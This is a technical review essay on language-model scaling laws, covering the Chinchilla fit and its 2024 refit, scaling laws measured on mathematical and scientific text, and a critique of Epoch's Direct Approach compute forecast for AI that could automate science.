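# Scaling laws for mathematics and scientific literature: what has been measured and what forecasts of automated science still lack

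## Scaling laws and why the training text matters

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a language model will perform from its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), its training text and the computation spent on training. To find one, researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to models that nobody has built. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 described the trend with a power law, a curve in which a quantity shrinks in proportion to some fixed power of the resource.

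Developers use these curves to plan training runs that they can afford only once. Forecasters also use them to estimate when AI could automate scientific work. The Direct Approach, from the research group Epoch, for instance, bases its estimate on a law fitted on internet text. But scientists publish in papers, many of them full of mathematics, and a law fitted on web pages may not hold for those papers.

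### Tokens, loss and entropy

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which a program called a tokenizer produces by splitting up the text. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rare one, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step of training, the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

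The loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The average over a long text is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats per token. A loss of 2.5 nats per token is equivalent to guessing among about twelve equally likely tokens.

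No model can bring this number to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "the sample came from" many continuations are reasonable, and the best possible predictor can only give each its proper probability. Write P for the true probabilities of the text and Q for the model's. Then

cross-entropy(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P), the entropy, is the average of −ln P over text drawn from P, which is the loss that a perfect predictor would still incur. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(P/Q) over the same text. It is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise, so it is the part of the loss that a better model could reduce. Experiments measure only the sum of the two terms. Nobody knows P for English, let alone for physics papers, so separating the terms requires a further assumption about how the loss changes as models grow.

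### The Chinchilla law

The most widely used assumption of this sort comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

and then built a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, to test the resulting advice. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, what would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited data, and Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, which cannot represent every pattern however long it trains. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training. The coefficients A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set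 how fast they shrink. Together the penalties make up the reducible loss, which estimates the KL divergence if E really is the entropy.

Training compute is approximately C = 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating the corrections takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this approximation with a full count for six models and found that the two agreed within about 10%. Li and colleagues note that it can fail for models that process very long documents, because part of the computation per token then grows with the length of the document.

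With C fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The lowest loss lies where shifting a little compute from one side to the other no longer helps, and calculus places that point at αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Substituting D = C/(6N) shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Put either back into its own penalty term and the same power comes out, so that along the compute-optimal line

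L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

A corrected fit is better for calculating losses. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure and found that the 2022 coefficients fitted them poorly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. Their refit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which gives the following losses.

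| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.160 | 0.826 | 2.803 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |

The model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens is close to the optimum. Spending the same compute on a model ten times larger leaves too little text to train it well and raises the loss by 0.27 nats. A hundredfold increase in compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, cuts the reducible loss from 0.713 to 0.314, or 44% of its earlier value, in line with the exponent αβ/(α+β) = 0.178. The total loss falls by only 16% because most of it is the irreducible term E. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute.

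The original coefficients also give a loss of 2.53 nats for the 1-billion-parameter model. But they put E at 1.69 instead of 1.82, and with their exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times the compute. Two curves can therefore agree almost perfectly where there are data and still differ on E and how quickly the loss approaches it. This makes any forecast that depends on the reducible loss uncertain, even for web text.

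The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it is optimal only for the training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers now train small models far past this ratio because small models are cheaper to run. The simpler curve in C does not describe those models, so one has to use the formula in N and D.

### Why a law belongs to its text

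The Chinchilla law comes from models trained on a mix of six text sources, none of which was a collection of scientific papers. The mix was 45% web pages from a DeepMind collection, 30% books, 10% web pages from a second collection called C4, 10% news, 4% computer code and 1% Wikipedia.

E depends on this mixture by definition, because different kinds of text have different entropies. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) kept the tokenizer and training recipe fixed across six datasets and obtained values of E from under 1 nat on code to over 2 nats on web text. A and B also vary with the text, because they reflect how much there is to learn and how hard the first steps of learning are.

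The exponents are more contentious. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4 and on code. They found that the best model size grew with compute as C^0.50 on C4 and C^0.53 on code, compared with C^0.49 on the full mixture, and suggested that their results were independent of the dataset so long as no text was repeated. But the exponent they compared, β/(α+β), only determines how to divide compute between parameters and tokens. If α and β were both twice as large on some other text, the division would be the same, but the exponent of the reducible loss would double. Their check therefore doesn't establish how fast the loss falls, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

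Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, tested the effect of training data on scaling directly, using artificial languages. He generated datasets of increasing grammatical complexity, measured how far the program gzip could compress each one, and trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 100 million tokens. As the data became harder to compress, the fitted α dropped from 1.05 to 0.56 and β from 1.31 to 0.14. I would not rely on those values, because E represents an entropy and cannot be negative, yet it is negative in four of the five reported fits and reaches −1693 in one. The direction of the shift is suggestive, but the experiment is too small, and its data too unlike real prose, to show how much mathematics would differ from the web.

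Theory has not settled whether the data exponent depends on the training text either. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent from two statistical properties of language. If that is right, a corpus with different statistics should have a different exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues instead that the exponents are universal and that the coefficients need explaining. On its account, language statistics predict a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which matches only the early part of training, while later training follows an exponent of about one third. The corrected Chinchilla value of 0.37 is a little closer to one third than the original 0.28, but a result from one corpus cannot show that the exponent is universal.

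*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that exponents can also change with the way the network learns and with the preprocessing of the data. For example, before Chinchilla, a team at OpenAI advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times more text for every tenfold increase in compute. Later work traced much of the disagreement with Chinchilla to learning-rate schedules and to which parameters each team counted. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found, however, that the choice of pretraining data determined how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another, while model size, tokenizer and even large changes of architecture had limited effect. A fair comparison of two domains therefore needs the same recipe for both, and one team's law for mathematics cannot be compared directly with another team's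 law for the web.

### Why raw losses on two corpora do not compare

If a model has a loss of 2.5 nats per token on both web pages and mathematics, it predicts the web pages better per byte, because their tokens are longer on average. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, ran public text samples through the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a current open model. English web text averaged 4.43 bytes per token and mathematical web text 3.28, partly because this tokenizer gives every digit its own token. A given number of bytes therefore produces 35% more tokens of mathematical text than of English web text. With two other current tokenizers, the difference is about 29%.

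The usual remedy is to convert the loss to bits per byte, for which *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss in nats per token) / ln 2

At Zhang and colleagues' token lengths, 2.5 nats per token equals 0.81 bits per byte on the web text and 1.10 on the mathematics.

Measuring in bits per byte gives the scores a common unit but doesn't correct for differences in entropy between texts. Hoffmann and colleagues scored Chinchilla on parts of *The Pile* (2021), an English corpus assembled from 22 sources. The model needed 0.667 bits per byte on web pages, 0.627 on papers from the preprint server arXiv, 0.504 on biomedical papers and 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems. The lower score on biomedical papers doesn't show that Chinchilla had learned biomedicine better than the web, because formal prose is repetitive. So is LaTeX, the markup language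 in which most mathematicians write. Once a LaTeX command has opened an equation, for example, the command that closes it is almost certain to follow. Predicting such stretches lowers the average but doesn't require following the argument between them. A fair comparison would use the distance between each score and the entropy of its own text, which can't be determined from a single model's score.

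Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte is also flawed, because models that have learned nothing receive different scores depending on their tokenizers. Among models with identical layers and training documents but 85 different tokenizers, they found a correlation of only −0.30 between bits per byte and problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. This result concerns changes of tokenizer, but they cite evidence that the probability models assign to correct reference solutions does track success as pretraining grows. Still, loss on mathematical text and ability to do mathematics are separate measurements.

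### Four ways to measure scaling in a domain

The cleanest experiment is to train models of many sizes from scratch on the domain's text alone and fit the Chinchilla formula to their losses, which gives E, the coefficients and the exponents for that text. The experiment takes a lot of compute, so the models tend to be small. It also differs from ordinary practice, in which models train on a lot of general text as well.

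Continued pretraining is closer to what developers do. They take a model already trained on general text and continue next-token training on a subject such as mathematics. The loss starts low because some of what the model learned from the web carries over. A law fitted to this later stage describes both the starting model and the mathematics, and its D usually counts only the new tokens.

Researchers can also measure the share of problems that models solve, rather than their loss, as parameters or compute increase. They sometimes use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. These scores are closer than loss to what forecasters want to know. But they can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a power law that fits the loss may not fit them. A model can also improve for a long time before it solves its first hard problem.

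Finally, a model can be trained on problems with rewards, a form of reinforcement learning. The model produces attempts, a checker marks them, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The model has no fixed text to imitate, so there is no text entropy to set a floor on the loss. The curve shows success against the compute spent on attempts and updates, and the Chinchilla formula does not predict its shape.

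Whether these experiments support a forecast of AI that automates science depends partly on whether they used mathematics or scientific papers, and on how large the models were. A program can check answers in mathematics but not most of what a journal paper contains, so evidence about one may not transfer to the other. Li and colleagues found that only 13 of the 51 papers they surveyed trained models with more than 2 billion parameters. They also found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a fitted law can safely be extrapolated.

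## Epoch's Direct Approach: a forecast of automated science built on an internet-text law

Epoch's forecast extends the Chinchilla law to estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model whose research papers experts could not tell from those of human scientists (Barnett and Besiroglu 2023, *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*). Barnett and Besiroglu expected such a model to be transformative, a term forecasters use for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

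An influential forecast that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 estimated the necessary compute by comparison with biological quantities such as the computation in a human brain. Its distribution spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu called their method the Direct Approach because it used the measured losses of language models instead. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), the post that introduced the method, Barnett wrote that it would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting, though he thought the existing models were probably worse.

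### From research papers to a sequential test

The method treats scientific research as the task of writing high-quality papers. Barnett acknowledged that scientists also form hypotheses, design experiments and collect data, but he argued that whatever produced a good, non-fraudulent paper presumably went through those steps. In the discussion under his post, he conceded that the method is really meant to predict only when models will reason reliably over long stretches of text. Such models might not change science quickly, because science requires more than good reasoning.

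The central assumption is that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model's papers had flaws that human papers lack, a judge could use them to tell the two apart. If no judge can tell them apart, the model must be at least as competent as the humans it imitates. The reverse does not hold, since a Go program can beat every human and still be easy to recognise. Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average amount of output a judge needs to reach a reliable verdict. In their example, a grandmaster can identify a chess program only after 250 moves. Most games end sooner, so the program probably plays at grandmaster strength or better.

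K-performance depends on the reducible loss. Let P again be the probabilities of human text and Q those of the model, and let D be the KL divergence, the average of ln(P/Q) per token. An ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities exactly reads human text one token at a time, starting from even odds. By Bayes' rule, each token multiplies the odds in favour of "human" by P/Q, so the log-odds fluctuate but rise by D per token on average. The judge stops at 90% confidence in either answer, which means odds of 9 to 1 for or against "human" and log-odds of +ln 9 or −ln 9.

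A judge who stops at 90% confidence is right nine times in ten. If the log-odds end exactly at a threshold, their average final value is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.8 ln 9. Wald's identity, a result from the theory of sequential tests, equates this average with the expected number of tokens K multiplied by the average step D. Hence

E[K] = 0.8 ln 9 / D ≈ 1.76 / D

This judge would need about 18 tokens to identify the output of a model with a reducible loss of 0.1 nats per token, and twice as many if the loss were halved. For 99% confidence the numerator rises to 0.98 ln 99, or about 4.5.

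The derivation needs two further assumptions to work for language. First, because tokens depend on the ones before them, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that language is stationary (its statistics do not drift) and ergodic (one sufficiently long sample represents the whole). The average evidence per token then still settles at D. Second, a judge who reads the model's output gathers evidence at the rate KL(Q‖P), but the loss measures KL(P‖Q), so the two must be roughly equal. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, re-derived the method and assumed that this holds once the model is close to human.

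### Slow judges and the length of a paper

Real experts don't know P and Q, so Barnett and Besiroglu model an expert as an ideal judge whose log-odds move more slowly by a constant factor s, the human slowdown factor. The test then takes s times as long. A judge who notices only a fraction 1/s of the evidence would take equally long on average. To find s, they proposed an experiment in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure whether a human wrote it. Volunteers would be rewarded for speed and good calibration.

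Epoch polled its own staff to estimate this parameter for its forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the resulting distribution has a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. Epoch calls the parameter perhaps its most subjective.

Liu tried to estimate the slowdown with data from a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a human or a bot. They were right 60 to 70% of the time. From the length of the messages, he calculated that players gained 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. The Chinchilla law implies 0.14 for GPT-4, so the slowdown is 5 to 14. This estimate is crude because the game mixed several models and the players were judging small talk, but it is well below the median of Epoch's poll.

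The last input is the length of text over which the model must escape detection. Epoch starts from a study of 120 million papers, which found an average length of 8.4 pages in 2014, and converts this to about 5,600 tokens. Its default distribution is wide, with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

### From the required loss to training compute

A model can go unrecognised by a human judge for k tokens only if its reducible loss is at most 1.76 × s/k, where s is the slowdown, or how many times more tokens a human judge needs than an ideal one. With Epoch's median slowdown, the limit for a 5,600-token paper is 0.017 nats per token. The 2022 coefficients give a reducible loss of about 0.25 for Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An ideal judge would recognise its output after 7 tokens and the median human judge after about 380.

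The scaling law then gives the compute. Liu writes the 2022 law along the compute-optimal line as

L − E = 1070 / C^0.154

with C in FLOP. The table solves this for C at three slowdown factors, always for a 5,600-token paper and 90% confidence. The last column uses the coefficients from the 2024 refit by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues.

| Slowdown factor | Reducible loss allowed (nats) | Compute, 2022 fit (FLOP) | Compute, 2024 refit (FLOP) |
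|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 1 × 10^36 | 2 × 10^33 |
| 53 | 0.017 | 2 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 290 | 0.091 | 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^25 |

Because the exponent is small, the required compute is very sensitive to the judge's speed and the paper's length. Under the 2022 fit, doubling either multiplies the required compute by about 90, and increasing either tenfold multiplies it by about three million.

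Barnett based his own estimate on a chart of this relationship. He reasoned that someone who thinks Chinchilla could reason coherently over the length of a tweet but not a short blog post should put the slowdown between 10 and 50. He extended the corresponding lines to the length of a scientific manuscript and got a central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a rough ceiling of 10^40. Liu puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the bottom of Barnett's central range is 50,000 times as much.

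### From compute to dates

Epoch estimates a date by simulating how much compute developers will have. Each run draws values for spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Spending starts at about $61 million for the largest training run of 2023 and levels off as it approaches a limit set as a share of world output. Better algorithms count as additional compute, at a baseline rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year that Epoch took from computer vision and then adjusted for language models. Transformative AI arrives in the year when this "effective" compute exceeds the requirement.

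Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a May 2024 explanation of the method, gives a default probability of transformative AI of 10% by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. Epoch changed the inputs several times, and the default has differed between versions. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* records an earlier output of 70% by 2050, with a median of 2036. Epoch now gives 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. It cautions that these outputs are not its authors' all-things-considered views.

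Much of the optimism comes from assumed progress in prices and algorithms, which Liu left out. Using a slowdown of 10 and a cost of $10 million for GPT-4, he calculated that a model able to sustain a 4,000-word paper would need two billion times GPT-4's compute, or about 4 × 10^34 FLOP, and would cost about 200 years of world output. He concluded that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT. Yet his compute figure is within Barnett's central range.

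The Direct Approach has an answer to Liu's conclusion because it offers the requirement only as an upper bound. Imitating scientists down to their phrasing is probably an inefficient way to automate science, and a system could do useful research long before it became indistinguishable from a human author. Epoch AI therefore moves its estimates towards 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run in 2023. It multiplies their distance from 10^25 in orders of magnitude by 5/7, so a requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30. The fraction is not based on a measurement but on Epoch's view that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high. Epoch also lowers the probability of requirements near or below 10^25, since models of that size had not transformed anything.

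The bound is "soft" because it holds only for given parameter values. The true requirement could exceed it if the scaling law flattens, or if writing a convincing paper takes less competence than doing real research.

### The internet text behind the law

The constants 1070 and 0.154 describe Chinchilla's training mixture, not scientific papers. Barnett himself warned that a law fitted to internet data might be a poor guide to the difficulty of learning scientific reasoning, and wrote that the analysis needed better data on how models scale on "higher quality distributions". When readers objected that loss varies by domain and that scaling laws probably do too, he largely agreed. He had used the Chinchilla fit because it was the best available, and hoped someone would replace it with a law for text such as scientific papers.

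Epoch gave some reason to think the law would extend to scientific text. According to Convergence Analysis's summary, Epoch's position is that nothing suggests it wouldn't. Barnett and Besiroglu also cite earlier work in which power laws fitted models of several kinds of data, not just language. This is evidence for the shape of the curve, but the forecast also depends on its coefficients. Two domains can both follow power laws and still need very different amounts of compute to reach the same reducible loss.

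Epoch AI says that its parameter guesses take the mismatch between internet and scientific data into account. Its simulation draws α and β from normal distributions centred on the 2022 values of 0.34 and 0.28, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. With A and B fixed, raising both exponents by 0.05 lowers the requirement in the 53-fold case from 2 × 10^31 to about 10^27 FLOP, and lowering both by 0.05 raises it to about 2 × 10^37. The exponents alone therefore matter about as much as the poll on human judges. If the exponents for scientific papers are systematically higher or lower than those for web text, widening the distributions doesn't correct their centres.

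The formula also depends only on the number of training tokens, not on their content. Adding a trillion tokens of celebrity news lowers the predicted loss exactly as much as adding a trillion tokens of physics. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that clear scaling laws exist only for the loss on a fixed training distribution, though people apply the idea much more broadly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted a separate law for mathematics and papers, so one can recompute the forecast with a law from a closer domain.

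### New discoveries and imperfect judges

Even with a law fitted on scientific papers, a low loss on existing papers might only show that a model can rehash what is known. One reader raised this objection with Barnett, arguing that significant new papers go beyond all earlier ones. Barnett called this a good point, but replied that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, and that models such as GPT-3.5 already wrote novel poems despite having trained only on existing text. I think the poems are weak evidence, because a poem can be new simply by combining familiar words in an unfamiliar way, whereas a new scientific claim also has to be true.

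Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, raised a related doubt about whether the assumption that language is ergodic holds for texts that contain new discoveries, since a model cannot train on papers from the future. He still considered the assumption respectable and didn't expect it to introduce much error.

The slowdown factor is a more serious problem because it weakens the inference that a model is competent if its papers are indistinguishable from a human's. That inference is strongest when the judge is ideal and would notice any defect. At Epoch's median slowdown, a paper that passes with a human expert still contains about 93 nats of evidence that a machine wrote it, and an ideal judge would recognise this after about 105 tokens, or roughly a paragraph. The evidence the expert misses might concern punctuation, but it might equally be a faulty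 step in a proof. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for a stronger judge, with tools and unlimited time. But a stronger judge pushes the slowdown towards 1, where the compute required under the 2022 fit is about 4 × 10^42 FLOP, which is above Barnett's ceiling.

Sempere disliked the slowdown model for other reasons. He argued that judges who knew their own slowdown factor could correct for it and reach a verdict sooner. He thought it more realistic that judges sometimes mistake a sign of a machine for a sign of a human. A model might write almost perfectly except for rare and glaring mistakes, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures. A single such mistake could push the judge's confidence far past the 90% threshold, but the derivation assumes that the log-odds stop right at it.

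### Whether E is the entropy of the text

The forecast uses L − E as the KL divergence, which is correct only if E equals the entropy of the text. One critic of Barnett's post argued that E is only the loss a particular architecture and training method would approach on particular data. Barnett answered that for a sufficiently flexible family of models, E should converge on the entropy, whatever the text. He admitted that real models probably would not reach it, partly because they can take in only a limited amount of preceding text.

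Even a small discrepancy between E and the entropy would upset the forecast. In the 53-fold case, the model must come within 0.017 nats per token of the true distribution. No amount of compute would get it that close if E were 0.02 nats above the entropy, and if E were below the entropy, the model would be closer to human text than the formula implies. Estimates of E are much less precise than this, since the 2022 fit and the 2024 refit differ by 0.13 nats.

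Liu compared the original E with independent estimates of the entropy. He converted E to 0.54 bits per character and placed most of the estimates, which came from guessing games and text compression, around 0.8. But most of those estimates are upper bounds, and the conversion depends on the tokenizer and the text, so the comparison can't show how far off E is.

### Extrapolation and the corrected fit

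Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the 53-fold case extrapolates the law to more than seven orders of magnitude more compute. The compute-optimal model would have about 80 trillion parameters and need 4 × 10^16 training tokens. The 120 million papers in Epoch's source, at 5,600 tokens each, would supply about one part in 60,000 of that. The forecast therefore applies a law fitted to internet text to scientific writing, at a scale that would require more scientific writing than anyone could collect.

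Barnett listed extrapolation among the method's weaknesses and added that Cotra's forecast also depends on it. Sempere expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether the scaling laws would continue to hold. He found the approach elegant and recommended publication, but wanted the authors to say more plainly that their result was a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

Changing the coefficients of the scaling law can greatly alter the forecast, even when the domain stays the same. In April 2024, Besiroglu, whose forecast relied on the Chinchilla law, published a corrected fit of that law with Erdil and other colleagues. Its steeper exponents lower the requirement by a factor of about 120 in the 53-fold case and by more than 500 at a slowdown of 10. At a slowdown of 290, the requirement falls below Liu's figure for GPT-4, but GPT-4 plainly did not write full-length papers that passed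 for scientists' work. Either that slowdown is too high or some other part of the method is wrong.

An automatic summary of the Convergence Analysis post likewise says that the correction shortens the timelines in Epoch's model. The correction should affect the dates less than it affects compute, because the simulation already rules out most low requirements. By varying the slowdown and the length threshold, Convergence Analysis could push the median decades later but never earlier than 2025.

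Epoch AI's stated uncertainty was too narrow to include the corrected value of B. It gives B a mean of 411 and a standard deviation of 25, so the refitted value of 2085 is about 67 standard deviations away. In a fit, B and β rise together and partly offset each other, but the simulation gives them separate distributions. The published model also lists A as 306, while the 2022 fit has 406. If the simulation used 306, it would understate the required compute by a factor of about two.

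Forecasters have not generally believed the output either. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put predictions from the XPT, a forecasting tournament, into Epoch's simulation. The simulation gave a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2070 with inputs from superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, and 65% with inputs from experts. When asked directly for the probability, the superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%. They may have doubted the model's structure or been inconsistent.

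Epoch AI last logged a change to the simulation in March 2024, when a redesign of its website disabled the interactive controls. The refit came a month later, and the page still shows the old exponents. Epoch has since tested competence at work more directly, by giving six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's work. It reported in November 2026 that none of them met the standard it expects of an employee.

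## The Harvard fits: separate scaling laws for six datasets, one of them mathematics and papers

In November 2024, Brandfonbrener and colleagues at Harvard University published something close to the scaling law for scientific text that Barnett had wanted for his forecast. They trained the same series of models on six datasets and fitted a separate law to each. One dataset, Proof-Pile-2, consists of scientific papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code. The study makes no forecast of automated science.

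### Six datasets, one recipe

Proof-Pile-2, built to train the open mathematics model Llemma, contains about 55 billion tokens. Roughly 29 billion come from arXiv papers, 15 billion from mathematical web pages (OpenWebMath), and 11 billion from mathematical code (AlgebraicStack), which ranges from numerical programs to formal proofs that a computer can check. Only about half of the corpus is papers, and those are mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, so a law fitted to it is weak evidence about laboratory biology or medicine.

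The other five datasets are more general or further from science. FineWeb is a filtered collection of web pages, and FineWeb-Edu is the part of it that a classifier rated as educational. SlimPajama mixes web pages with books, code, papers and Wikipedia. The SmolLM Corpus combines educational web pages with textbooks written by a language model, and StarCoder is computer code.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 models on each dataset, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters and between 2 × 10^17 and 4.84 × 10^19 FLOP per model. At the largest of these budgets, the best model had about 750 million parameters, which leaves enough compute for about 11 billion tokens. They recorded the loss only at the end of each run. The learning rate (the size of each correction to the parameters) rises and then gradually falls during training, so a run stopped halfway has a higher loss than one planned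 to end there.

They then trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each dataset, using 10^21 FLOP per model, about 20 times the largest earlier budget. They left these six models out of the fits to test how well the curves extrapolate. Each model processed about 50 billion tokens, which for Proof-Pile-2 is almost the whole dataset.

The training recipe was the same for all six datasets, so differences between the six laws come from the text. All models processed text in pieces of 512 tokens, less than a tenth of the length of the 5,600-token paper in Epoch's forecast.

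### The fitted laws

Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted two formulas to the results, the first of which is the Chinchilla formula. The last column of the table, calculated from the exponents, shows how much compute must grow to halve the reducible loss.

| Dataset | E (nats) | A | B | α | β | Compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 2.15 | 1,640 | 4,200 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 26 times |
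| SlimPajama | 2.01 | 2,050 | 6,020 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 23 times |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.00 | 2,520 | 7,160 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 22 times |
| SmolLM Corpus | 1.55 | 2,440 | 6,920 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 23 times |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 1.33 | 3,770 | 3,590 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 20 times |
| StarCoder | 0.86 | 7,750 | 4,190 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 17 times |

Proof-Pile-2 has a much lower loss floor than FineWeb, and its reducible loss falls somewhat faster. Its A is more than twice as large, which alone would raise the loss of small models, but its higher exponent α outweighs this in any model with more than about 33,000 parameters. The smallest model in the study had 20 million.

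The second formula combines the effects of parameters and data before applying the last power:

L = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β

The reducible loss is (A/N)^α with unlimited data and (B/D)^β with unlimited parameters, so the exponents mean the same as before, but the coefficients have different units. For Proof-Pile-2, the fit gives E = 1.32, A = 2.14 × 10^7, B = 3.29 × 10^8, α = 0.45 and β = 0.46. For FineWeb, it gives E = 2.17, A = 6.79 × 10^7, B = 9.31 × 10^8, α = 0.41 and β = 0.45.

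When fitted to the same models, the combined formula halves the difference in α between the two datasets, from 0.08 to 0.04. Mathematics has the steeper exponent under both formulas.

### Predicting one loss from another

The main result of the study concerns pairs of models. Take two models of the same size that trained on the same number of tokens, one on dataset 0 and the other on dataset 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that their losses obey

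L₁ − E₁ ≈ K (L₀ − E₀)^κ

They call this a shifted power law because each loss has its own floor subtracted first. The two floors come from the separate fits, which leaves only K and κ to estimate. K sets the ratio between the two reducible losses, and κ is the ratio of their exponents. If κ is 1, the reducible loss falls at the same rate on both datasets.

From FineWeb-Edu to Proof-Pile-2, the coefficient K is 0.60 and the exponent κ is 1.07. A model 0.30 nats above the floor on FineWeb-Edu thus corresponds to one about 0.17 nats above the floor on Proof-Pile-2. When the first gap shrinks tenfold, the second shrinks 11.7-fold. Across all pairs of datasets, κ lies between 0.88 and 1.13, while K ranges from 0.55 to 1.72, so the datasets differ mainly in their coefficients, not their exponents. In their December 2024 summary of the work, Brandfonbrener and colleagues interpret these values as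 differences in how efficiently models can learn each dataset.

Although a κ of 1.07 is close to 1, the difference matters in a long extrapolation. Suppose a forecaster wants a reducible loss of 0.001 nats. The factor K = 0.60 alone reduces the compute needed on Proof-Pile-2 to about a tenth of that needed on FineWeb-Edu, and the extra 0.07 in κ reduces it by another factor of seven.

This relationship is the reason for the combined formula. Raising the sum of the two Chinchilla penalties to the power κ does not give another sum of two such penalties, so the Chinchilla formula cannot hold exactly for both datasets unless κ is 1. The combined formula keeps its form under translation, which multiplies both exponents by κ and leaves the compute-optimal model size unchanged. A developer would therefore use the same model size for mathematics as for web pages. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call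 this a strong conclusion that holds roughly for their six datasets and may fail for others.

They also tested whether the relationship reduces the number of models needed to fit a law for a new dataset. They started with the 88 models trained on one dataset and only 8 trained on a new one. Pairing the 8 new models with their counterparts determines K, κ and the new floor, which convert the old law into a law for the new dataset. They scored each law by R², the share of the variation in loss it explains across all 88 models on the new dataset. The translated laws scored 0.986 to 0.991, almost the same as laws fitted to all 88 models, while laws fitted to the 8 models alone scored between 0.450 and 0.975. Eight models trained on Proof-Pile-2 were enough to rebuild its law from the FineWeb-Edu law.

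This greatly reduces the compute needed to fit a law for a new domain, and someone with a clean corpus of journal papers could use the method directly. But a high R² is weak evidence that the estimate of the loss floor, E, is accurate. Most of the variation in the losses is between very small models and larger ones, so a law can have an R² of 0.99 even if its estimate of E is too inaccurate for forecasting.

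### Training on the web and testing on papers

The AI systems in Epoch's forecast would train on general text but write papers. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also examined this kind of mismatch by testing each model on the datasets it had not trained on. The same shifted power law described the results, but with a higher minimum loss. Even when extrapolated to unlimited scale, models trained on one dataset did not come close to the loss of models trained directly on the other. Transfer from web pages to code also showed diminishing returns, with models that were already very good at English improving little on code.

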